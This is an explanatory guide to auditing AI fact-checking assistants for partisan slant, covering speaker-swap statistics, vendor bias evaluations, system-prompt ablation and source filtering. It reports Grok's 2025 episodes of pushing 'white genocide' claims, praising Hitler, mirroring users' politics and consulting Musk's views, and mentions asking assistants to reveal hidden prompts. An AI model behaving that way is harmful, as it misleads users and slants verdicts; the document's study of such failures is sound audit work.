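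Auditors often want to compare results by topic, label and type of speaker too. With 20 independent comparisons, a fair tool has a 64% chance of failing at least one at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. The worked example's p-value of 0.0039 would miss that threshold, but it would be low enough for up to 12 comparisons. Chalehchaleh and colleagues used Holm-Bonferroni, a somewhat less strict variant that applies the full correction to the smallest p-value and progressively weaker corrections to the rest. It is simpler to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as leads for further tests.

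### What researchers have found by swapping speakers

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement, rather than whether it was true. They saw the statements either without a source or with one of nine attributions, and gave 192,000 ratings in all. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. When the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models. The largest drop was 6.18%, for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner.

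The effect was much larger on some topics. For statements on international relations, the Chinese attribution lowered agreement by 24.43% for DeepSeek and 14.22% for Grok 2, but only 2.64% for OpenAI's o3-mini. On the war in Gaza, the Chinese attribution slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement, while an American attribution lowered it. Reporting only the average would have hidden both the large effect and the reversal.

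DeepSeek's explanations suggest why this happened. It gave one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. It judged whether the opinion suited the speaker instead of how much it agreed with the statement. A fact-checking assistant could make the same mistake with a Republican who praises a carbon tax, so the auditor should include claims that members of either party might plausibly make.

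Three of the models tended to agree more with unattributed statements, so part of the 6.18% may be a reaction to seeing any source. Comparing "a person from China" with "a person from France" avoids this problem. In a party swap, the auditor should likewise compare the Republican label with the Democratic one and use the unlabeled version only as extra information.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, asked four models to label 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, neutral or negative about immigration. They gave each statement to the models with one of four party names or none, ten times over. Compared with no party name, the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements,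 human coders had reacted only to those two parties, but the models also reacted to the center-left and center-right ones.

Some of that reaction is reasonable. One of the statements, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", is vague, and the party's name is a good clue to its meaning. The experiment therefore shows how a label can affect a model's interpretation of a vague claim, but not that party labels distort judgments of truth. If the tool interprets "we secured the border" differently for each party, it can give different verdicts while judging each interpretation correctly. Precise claims leave less room for this, and the auditor can ask the tool to restate the claim before judging it. The newest models in the experiment, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

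Chalehchaleh and colleagues collected true-or-false verdicts from six models on 8,243 statements from LIAR, a collection of PolitiFact claims. They presented each statement with the speaker's job title in neutral, male and female forms. Switching between two forms changed between 5.8% and 23.6% of verdicts, depending on the model and the pair of forms. The highest rate came from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, when the title switched between male and female. Most of these changes canceled out, and the error rates for male and female speakers differed by no more than 2.81 percentage points in any of the six models.

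Five of the six models nevertheless had a statistically significant lean in some comparison. The strongest effects went against men, and the researchers describe those against women as negligible. With more than 8,000 statements, even a shift of about one point can be statistically significant, so the size of a shift matters more than its p-value. Verdicts can also change when the same prompt is repeated, and how often this happens depends on the model. When AlDahoul and Zaki submitted the same prompts twice to newer Claude models, 96 to 97% of the verdicts matched.

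Zhanar Lamasheva has applied the party swap to LIAR in a code repository created on October 5, 2026, which AlDahoul and Zaki list as concurrent work. Her design is closer to the test described here than the others because it changes the party label on claims that have a truth rating. But LIAR is an awkward source for this test because its statements come from real politicians, and a model's training data may include PolitiFact's article on a claim. The model could then recall both the verdict and the real speaker, and a swapped label would have little effect. The auditor can check for this by adding newly written claims and seeing whether the label affects those more.

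### Testing one attribute at a time

A swap test that changes only the party can miss a slant that depends on the topic, because opposite leans on two topics can cancel out. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one attribute depends on another.

Looking at combinations can produce the opposite error. Suppose a tool rates 40% of claims false when the speaker is a Democratic man, 43% for a Republican man, 44% for a Democratic woman and 47% for a Republican woman. Republican women fare worst, and an auditor might announce a special bias against them. But being a Republican adds 3 points for both sexes and being a woman adds 4 points in both parties, so the 47% is just the sum of two separate effects. The interaction is the difference between the party effects for women and for men:

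(47 − 44) − (43 − 40) = 0

If the figure for Republican women were 52%, the interaction would be 5 points.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often auditors would make this error. Many audits flag a combination of attributes if it fares worse than each attribute alone. The researchers built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions between attributes and applied this rule to 738 combinations in each. It wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset. Their own method, which compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09. When they added real interactions to the data, their method found 84% of them, while the common rule found 32% even with an improved significance test.

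Their study examined the traits that models attribute to invented Indian people, but the same arithmetic applies to fact-checks. They also found that rounding answers to a questionnaire scale creates interactions by itself, and verdict labels also round scores. Suppose a claim gets a falsity score of 45 when the speaker is a Democratic man, and the score rises by 3 if the speaker is a Republican and by 3 if the speaker is a woman. Only the Republican woman's claim, at 51, passes a cutoff of 50 and gets the label "mostly false". The labels show an interaction that the scores do not, so the auditor should look for interactions in the scores.

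Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many claims as detecting an overall shift of the same size, so few outsiders could test more than one or two. The interaction between party and topic is the obvious choice, since a partisan premise is likely to concern particular topics.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for political bias

The companies that make the underlying models run their own political tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one that resembles a test with mirrored claims. A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for a persuasive essay in favor of Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay in favor of the Republican policy. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Another model grades the two answers for even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing views, and refusals. A model that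 defended one side in three detailed paragraphs and the other in bullet points would score low on even-handedness.

Among six models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not quite equal, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their makers' system prompts but ran Gemini and GPT-5 without any. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably affect the result.

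Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. As a check, Anthropic had other models grade a sample. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet's judgments of even-handedness 94% of the time and GPT-5 92%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. These percentages need the same correction for chance as those for human fact-checkers. The six models' scores average 89.5%. Two graders who each passed that share of pairs at random would agree on 81% of them, so 92% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.57.

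The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. In an appendix on 250 of the prompts, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer politely avoided the request, for instance by remarking that the issue is complex. It also passed some where both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude failed such pairs. The two graders had the same instructions but seem to have interpreted "even-handed" differently, so a model's score depends partly on which model grades it.

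OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that varies the slant of the user instead. It has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 on five axes:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
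- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing a political question without good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The worst scores for its older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, the model Caulfield built Deep Background for. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

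OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased under the same estimate. The rate among political responses would matter more for a fact-checking assistant, which constantly receives political claims.

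These evaluations cover behavior that verdict audits miss, because a tool could give both parties identical labels and still lecture one side's supporters, volunteer its own opinions or refuse to explain one party's position. OpenAI's design also suggests varying the wording of the question. People seldom submit claims in neutral language, so an auditor could keep the claim and the speaker fixed and change "Is this true?" to "Is this crook lying again?"

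Neither company's test measures whether verdicts are correct or equally strict. A model can write two equally good essays about a tax cut and still rate one party's budget errors more severely. Even-handedness can also be the wrong standard, because a fact-checker shouldn't treat a false claim as favorably as its true denial. OpenAI's test excludes answers that rely on web search, although an assistant gets most of its evidence that way. A good score for an underlying model also doesn't show that a customized assistant would score well. According to Anthropic's page, developers who build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

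An auditor can combine the two approaches by grading the explanations for each pair of swapped verdicts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists wording to look for, such as verbs that cast doubt on one side ("claimed" rather than "stated") and hedges attached only to inconvenient facts. The auditor should remove the party names before grading to reduce the effect of the grader's own politics. The auditor could also use graders from two companies and have people read the pairs on which the graders disagree, which would guard against the kind of difference Anthropic found between Claude and GPT-5.

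## Instructions: testing what the system prompt adds

A swap test can show that a tool is stricter with Republicans than with Democrats, but not why. The slant may come from the operator's system prompt or from the underlying model. An auditor can often find out which, because many underlying models are available without the operator's instructions.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and calculates the probability of each token from all the text before it. In a customized assistant, that text begins with the system prompt, and the user's claim comes later. A sentence in the system prompt can therefore affect every step of the check, from the search queries to the label, even if it doesn't mention the claim.

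A system prompt instruction has the largest effect on claims where the model's verdict is uncertain. Suppose an instruction lowers the log-odds of a favorable label by 0.6 on every claim. A 55% chance of calling a claim "mostly true" would fall to 40%, while a 98% chance would fall only to about 96%. An audit that uses only clear claims could easily miss such an instruction.

### Four kinds of instruction

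Some instructions tell the model to distrust a class of sources. In July 2025 xAI told its model Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. A left-leaning operator could write "assume that research from business-funded institutes is biased". Both instructions reduce the weight of evidence that one party cites more often, without naming a party. Such an instruction can also be narrow. In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results containing claims that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

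Other instructions fix the answer on a single topic. An operator could tell the model that voter ID laws suppress turnout, or that they don't, and change nothing else. The tool's average over many topics would hardly change.

A persona gives the model an identity, such as "a progressive fact-checker" or "a conservative one", and the model infers what such a person would say. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes an extreme case, a Grok character instructed to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world.

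Instructions that seem to affect only tone may also change verdicts. A checker told to be blunt may choose "false" over "mostly false", and one told to match the user's tone may also match the user's politics.

### How xAI changed Grok's prompt in 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling X users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, according to xAI, an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt had made Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic". Grok's system prompts then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Users noticed the change only because it affected unrelated conversations, and a more carefully written instruction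 would have affected only questions about South Africa.

In early July xAI added the sentence about biased media and another telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The previous prompt had only warned it not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media. Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *No Grok No*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when someone asked the same question about Republicans, Grok answered that electing more of them "isn't inherently bad". These answers are opinions rather than verdicts, and the second came later in the same thread, so the first may have influenced it.

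On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison guessed that the two new sentences were to blame, since they were the obvious suspects in the published prompt. xAI tested the prompt by removing lines and identified different ones, including a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and others telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and be engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update had brought these old instructions back by mistake and that they were live for 16 hours. Willison could not find the line about offending people in the history of xAI's published prompts. An auditor who had read those prompts would therefore have suspected the two new sentences and could not have found the instructions that were responsible.

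xAI also found that these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread. In a fact-checking assistant, this could produce different verdicts on the same claim for liberal and conservative users. To test for it, an auditor can put the same claim at the end of two threads, one full of liberal posts and one full of conservative posts.

xAI kept changing Grok's system prompt. It removed the "politically incorrect" sentence on the night of July 8, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. On July 11 it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. An auditor who ran a single test over this period would have mixed the effects of several prompts.

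Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that no line in the prompt told it to do this. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" and said it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

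### What the New York Times measured

The New York Times tested how much the prompt changes affected Grok's politics. Its reporters used 41 political questions from NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. They asked Grok the questions through its API under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. This separates the effect of the prompt from that of a new model, which comparing old posts on X can't do.

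By July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that about a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left. Overall, the answers had become more conservative since May, with one interruption. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved answers sharply to the left and that xAI reversed it within days.

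The example closest to a fact-check concerned whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June it told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Under the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. The June and July answers don't contradict each other, because one side could commit more attacks while the other killed more people, so the slant may have come from choosing whether to count attacks or deaths.

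The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the public bot's slant. However, answers like ChatGPT's aren't necessarily neutral, since several studies have found that language models lean left.

The leftward shift on social questions is harder to explain. The instructions told Grok whom to distrust but not what to conclude about abortion, so it may have relied more on positions from its training. Those could be to the left of the media's on some topics and to the right on others. Whatever the cause, an operator can't be sure which way a general instruction will move a particular verdict.

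With 41 questions, the overall count is weak evidence of a general shift. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, prompts equally likely to move an answer either way would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The contrast between economic and social questions is more informative. Another limitation is that political questionnaires measure opinions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* calls them an "imperfect proxy" for a chatbot's leaning. A tool's answers about taxes could change while its ratings of every claim about the budget stayed the same. The Times's method of changing only the prompt would work equally well with factual claims.

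### Personas and motivated reasoning

Even a one-line persona can make a large difference, as Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*. They told six small open models to answer as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The models then rated how likely they were to endorse each of 7,730 tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). Half the tweets used a persuasion technique, such as name-calling or an appeal to fear. The estimated average ratings were:

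| Persona | Plain tweets | Tweets with a persuasion technique |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Typical user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Right-leaning | 3.43 | 3.43 |

The left and right personas rated plain tweets almost the same but differed by a full point on the others. In passages from news articles, the gap was 0.24 points without a persuasion technique and 0.52 with one. The models were imitating partisans and may have relied on stereotypes, so this doesn't show that conservatives are easier to persuade. The models were also small, and a model can endorse a tweet without labeling it true. Still, the results are a good reason to submit claims in their original, loaded wording. If an auditor rewrites "gutted Medicaid" as "reduced Medicaid spending", the persona's effect might disappear.

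Grok's documented changes mostly aimed to move it to the right. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two customized checkers, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Both used GPT-5.1 with web search. A system prompt told each bot to reflect its side's ideology, and a source filter restricted it to news sites on that side, such as the Guardian and Mother Jones for the left bot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right bot. Both also had to cite a fact-checking source, such as Snopes, where possible. Each answer began with "true", "false" or "unverifiable" and ran to fewer than 300 words.

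The researchers chose 132 recent political headlines, half of them true and half false, with equal numbers favorable to each party. They recruited 705 Americans, who each rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, checked them with a bot, and rated them again. In the first study, 412 people checked four headlines with each bot. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight.

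Across the two studies, the left bot correctly labeled 90 to 91% of false headlines and 88 to 91% of true ones. The right bot correctly labeled 85 to 91% of false headlines and 80 to 86% of true ones. Each bot had its own list of sources as well as its own persona, so these results don't show that a conservative persona makes a model less accurate. Most of the true headlines came from Reuters and the Associated Press, and the right bot's permitted sites may have covered fewer of those stories. The accuracy figures also don't show which party each bot's errors favored.

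People changed their minds even when the bot was wrong. When the bot correctly called a headline true, trust in it rose by 0.93 points in the first study and 1.09 in the second. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points. When it wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by only 0.45 and 0.27 points. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, although in the second study it raised trust in true headlines by 0.19 points. The bots probably erred more often on difficult headlines, which people may already have been less certain about. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a tool that wrongly rejects one party's true claims does more damage than one that accepts the other party's false ones.

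Most participants recognized the bots' politics, having seen lists of example outlets and a blue or red badge on each citation showing its political side. But the bot's politics made little difference to how much their trust in the headlines changed. In the first study, when true headlines were far from a participant's own views, a bot that seemed politically distant raised trust in them less than one that seemed more moderate, but false headlines showed no such pattern. When people could choose a bot, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates picked the left one, and 64% of conservatives picked the right one. Displaying a tool's slant therefore doesn't ensure that readers will discount its verdicts.

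Subtler cues may not affect models as they affect people. Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that leads to a conclusion one already wants. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of it with ten language models and no personas. In one of the original studies, people followed their party's position more closely when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation. The models did not reproduce the human results. Across all four studies, their average answers never correlated strongly with people's. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in one study. Many comparisons were impossible because the models declined to answer too often.

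This failure doesn't contradict the persona experiments. Pate and colleagues cite two other studies in which models showed something like motivated reasoning after receiving a political affiliation or a goal. Subtle cues may also still affect models, perhaps strongly but in different ways than they affect people. An auditor therefore can't use human psychology to decide which sentences in a prompt are harmless.

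### Comparing the assistant with its underlying model

To measure what the customization adds, the auditor runs the same claims through the assistant and through its underlying model. Without instructions, the underlying model might write an essay instead of a verdict, so the auditor gives it a short prompt containing only the assistant's label definitions and a request to use them. The model version, the search tool and the dates should be the same for both.

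Take a sample of 300 claims from each party, with the same mix of true and false claims for both:

| Rated false | Party A | Party B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 168 (56%) | 132 (44%) | 12 points |
| Underlying model | 159 (53%) | 135 (45%) | 8 points |

The customization accounts for the difference between the two gaps:

(56 − 44) − (53 − 45) = 12 − 8 = 4 points

The remaining 8 points come from the underlying model, or from a difference between the parties' claims that the sampling missed. The operator's prompt did not add those 8 points, but users still receive verdicts with a gap of 12, so an auditor should report all three figures. The figures can also show that a customization offsets a slant. If the underlying model had a gap of 8 points and the assistant had none, the operator would have shifted the verdicts 8 points against party B relative to party A, making the tool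 more even-handed.

If 60 of the 600 verdicts differ between the assistant and the underlying model, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point estimate runs from about −1 to 9 points, so the customization might have added nothing. The auditor would need about 980 claims from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect. Taking majority verdicts from repeated runs would usually reduce the number of claims needed.

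The subtraction can also mislead if the parties' samples contain different shares of false claims. For example, 60% of party A's sampled claims might be false and 40% of party B's. If the underlying model catches 70% of the false claims and never rejects a true one, it rates 42% of A's claims and 28% of B's false, a gap of 14 points. If the assistant catches 90% and also never rejects a true claim, it rates 54% and 36% false, a gap of 18. The extra 4 points come entirely from the assistant's greater accuracy, but the subtraction would count them as slant. If both parties had the same share of false claims, both gaps would be zero.

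### Removing one sentence at a time

If the prompt is available, the auditor can look for the sentence responsible by deleting one sentence at a time and rerunning the claims. xAI used such removal tests to find the lines behind Grok's antisemitic posts. With a 20-sentence prompt and 600 claims, testing the complete prompt and its 20 shortened versions requires 12,600 checks. At one search per check and the $7 per 1,000 searches that He and colleagues paid, the searches would cost about $88, plus the cost of the model.

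Noise is a bigger obstacle than money to testing each sentence of the prompt separately. A sample too small to establish a 4-point effect for the whole prompt is also too small to show how much each of 20 sentences contributes. It is better to delete half the prompt first, see which half produces the effect, and continue within that half. The auditor should then confirm the result on new claims, because with so many comparisons one sentence will probably seem responsible for the effect by chance.

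Deleting a sentence also changes the prompt's length and the position of everything after it. The auditor can avoid this by replacing the sentence with an irrelevant one of the same length, such as one about date formats. Swapping one irrelevant sentence for another gives an estimate of how much the gap varies through noise alone. As a positive control, the auditor can add an openly partisan line, such as "judge Democrats more strictly", and check that the gap changes. If it doesn't, the claims may be too clear-cut to reveal the effect of a subtler instruction.

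Two sentences may have the same effect. If one tells the assistant to distrust newspapers and another tells it not to repeat official sources, deleting either might leave the gap at 12 points, while deleting both reduces it to 8. An auditor who only deleted sentences one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The auditor should therefore also start from the plain prompt and add each sentence on its own. If each raises the gap from 8 to 12, they are redundant. If two sentences work only in combination, deleting either removes the effect, and adding either alone does nothing.

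A sentence in the system prompt that looks politically neutral can have a political effect when combined with the model's habits. Grok 4 searched for Musk's views partly because it had information that xAI had made it. If that information came from a line such as "You are Grok, built by xAI", removing the line might have stopped the searches.

### When the prompt is secret

An auditor who can't see the system prompt can still compare the assistant with its underlying model if the operator names that model or the auditor can identify it. This comparison measures the effect of the whole customization, including any source filter or further training, so it can't show which part caused a difference.

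Asking the assistant to reveal its instructions sometimes works, but the answer may be incomplete or wrong. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, refused to show its prompt. Willison later noted that this might have been a display error, and that a prompt another user had obtained might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4's instructions. The auditor can check a leaked prompt by giving it to the underlying model and comparing the verdicts with the live assistant's. If they differ by more than the assistant's own verdicts vary between runs, either the leaked text is incomplete, out of date or false, or something else in the assistant differs.

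Published prompts need the same check, as the missing lines in July 2025 showed. As of September 2026, xAI (now listed on GitHub as SpaceXAI) had last updated its collection of Grok prompts on November 18, 2025. It has since released Grok 4.20, which it promoted as "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Either Grok 4.20 kept an old prompt or xAI did not publish the new one there. In April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

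Musk promoted Grok 4.20 with screenshots comparing it with rivals. When asked for a yes or no answer on whether Trump was racist, Grok answered "No", while ChatGPT and Claude declined to choose. Another post showed Grok answering "yes" and ChatGPT "no" when asked whether Trump was right to authorize a strike on Iran. These screenshots show that the products differ, but not whether the prompt or the model causes the difference. They also come from people promoting one of the products.

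Regular testing can reveal changes that an operator doesn't announce. The auditor submits the same set of claims every day and looks for sudden changes in the verdicts. Some of the prompts Grok used in July 2025 lasted only three or four days, so a weekly test could have missed them. If the assistant's verdicts change on a day when the underlying model's stay the same, the operator has probably altered the customization.

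An instruction about one narrow topic is the hardest to find from outside. If it affects one political claim in 1,000, a random sample of 600 has a 45% chance of including at least one such claim, and a single odd verdict would look like an ordinary error. The auditor can make detection more likely by adding claims about subjects in which the operator has an obvious interest, such as its owner, competitors and political allies. Such a test would probably have detected the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump.

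## Sources: when the evidence is filtered before the verdict

A source filter determines which evidence reaches the model, which then judges it according to the system prompt. If the filter removes every page that supports a claim, even a fair model will probably call the claim unsupported.

### From query to passages

The model first decides whether to search. With OpenAI's search tool, this depends on the user's prompt and the operator's settings. In *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, the developer rhyannonjoy found that the model skipped the search for static facts and trivial arithmetic. A source filter does not affect such answers, because they come from the model's training.

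If the model does search, it first writes a query. The queries "voter ID laws reduce turnout" and "voter ID laws no effect on turnout" will probably bring up different studies. The search engine drops pages from sites the operator has excluded, ranks the others, and passes text from the highest-ranked ones to the model. The model writes its answer from these passages and links to some of the pages.

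An operator can intervene at every step. In the system prompt, the operator can specify what the model should search for and which outlets it should treat as reliable. The settings of Perplexity's search tool, as TanStack documents them, include date limits and the number of results, from 1 to 20. A seemingly harmless date limit that admits only the past month's pages could exclude last year's court ruling, which would help whichever side lost. With three results instead of 20, the ranking matters more because the model never receives the fourth page.

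The search tool may not apply the filter as the operator set it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that the tool consulted blocked sites in 13 of 213 tests. This is only one report, but it is a good reason to check an operator's published list of sites against the pages the assistant used.

### Truth Social's search tool

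Truth Social, the social network owned by President Trump's media company, launched Truth Search AI in August 2025. For *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, Axios put seven questions, such as "Did Donald Trump lose the 2020 election?", to the new tool and to the free public version of Perplexity at about the same time. In each of the seven answers on Truth Social, FoxNews.com was the most common source or the only one. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version's sources included Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, and the two tools had no sources in common.

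Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social would have set any limits on sources. Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, reports that a Perplexity spokesman first said Truth Social had used a "source selection" feature, then said only that it probably had, because Perplexity cannot see what developers do with its technology. Trump Media did not answer Axios's questions. Trump Media had sued both Axios and the Washington Post, Harwell's newspaper, for defamation, so neither outlet was a disinterested tester. But anyone with an account could put the same questions to the chatbot, and its choice of sources is hard to explain without a filter.

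Axios found, however, that Truth Search AI's answers were generally similar to public Perplexity's. When Harwell tested claims Trump had just posted, the tool answered that crime in Washington was not "totally out of control" and that the evidence did not support his claim about tariffs lifting the stock market. It also reported that Barack Obama had the highest favorability of any living president, citing a Fox News article. The news site The Bulwark later got similar answers on tariffs and January 6, according to Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs*. Journalists choose questions that will make a story, so these examples can't show how often the tool contradicts Trump.

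Brookings tested the tool more systematically, along with six other chatbots, using two quizzes designed for people. In the Political Compass Test, respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements, on topics from globalization to abortion, and get separate scores for their economic and social views. The Pew Research Center's quiz has 16 questions and a single scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers asked each question three times, in a new chat each time, and told the chatbot to choose one of the listed answers. If it refused, they repeated the instruction up to five times. They entered its most frequent answer into the quiz, or the middle one if all three differed.

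Truth Search AI cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but it scored as liberal on both Compass scales and as "outsider left" on Pew's. By contrast, Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab had fine-tuned, scored as the most conservative of the seven. Many of Truth Search AI's links had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for independent broadcasters, only one of the linked articles was about public broadcasting. Others were about the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations.

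If the retrieved pages didn't help, the model may have relied on what it learned in training. The quizzes also include questions about preferences, which no news article can settle, so a source filter has little chance of affecting the results. The questions about the 2020 election are easy because that election appears thousands of times in a model's training data. A filter should matter most for recent or obscure claims. But Harwell's questions about tariffs and crime were recent, so training can't be the whole explanation. Conservative outlets also report facts that are inconvenient for conservatives, as Fox News did in its article about Obama.

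Truth Search AI would look right-wing to an auditor who scored only its links and left-wing to one who used only the quizzes. The two measurements have to be separate because either kind of slant can occur without the other. A tool could cite the same budget office for everyone and still judge one party's errors more severely. Slanted links are also harmful even when the verdict is correct, because a user who follows them reads only one side's coverage.

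### How far different evidence moves a verdict

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, deliberately slanted a fact-checking system's search for evidence and tracked the effect on its verdicts. The system has a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write imaginary fact-checking passages about a claim, then searches a fixed collection of texts for documents that resemble those passages. For 500 claims, the researchers told the model to write passages that supported the claim, refuted it or presented both sides.

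They compared the resulting sets of documents using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of documents found by both searches by the number found by either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones, so about half the documents changed, but the verdicts changed little. Compared with the system's ordinary version, the supporting instruction lowered the share of "refuted" verdicts from 66.8% to 62.8% and raised "supported" from 28.4% to 32.4%. The other two instructions changed no label's share by more than 0.8 percentage points.

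Changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in these totals. For a false claim linking the Republican Matt Gaetz to a hospice company's fraud, the supporting search led to "conflicting evidence", the refuting and balanced ones to "refuted", and the ordinary one to "not enough evidence". More importantly, every version searched the same collection, so the contrary evidence was always available, whereas a source filter removes it. When the researchers gave the model no documents, it answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of claims, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary version, and their verdicts matched on only 31% of claims.

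Llama also refused to write some of the supporting passages, affecting 94 of the 500 claims, compared with no more than five in any other version. It would not support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, or a claim that leaked documents showed the Trump administration accusing the singer Billie Eilish of destroying the country. One example about Trump doesn't establish a political pattern. But a model that won't look for support for certain claims will find less of it, so an auditor with access to the search step should count such refusals by party.

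A source's trust rating can also change while the evidence stays the same. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, introduce a test called TrustSwap, which gives the model a claim and several passages, each with a source-trust label such as "high" or "low". The test then swaps the high and low labels without changing the texts or the sources' names. Su and colleagues argue that the labels should affect the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but not its verdict.

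Confidence and requests for evidence each responded as intended in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdicts changed too. Among answers in which the model was at least 70% confident before or after the exchange, the Qwen3 models changed 4 to 23% of their verdicts, depending on the model, the claims and the prompt. Veri-R1, a small model trained to verify claims, changed 16 to 50%.

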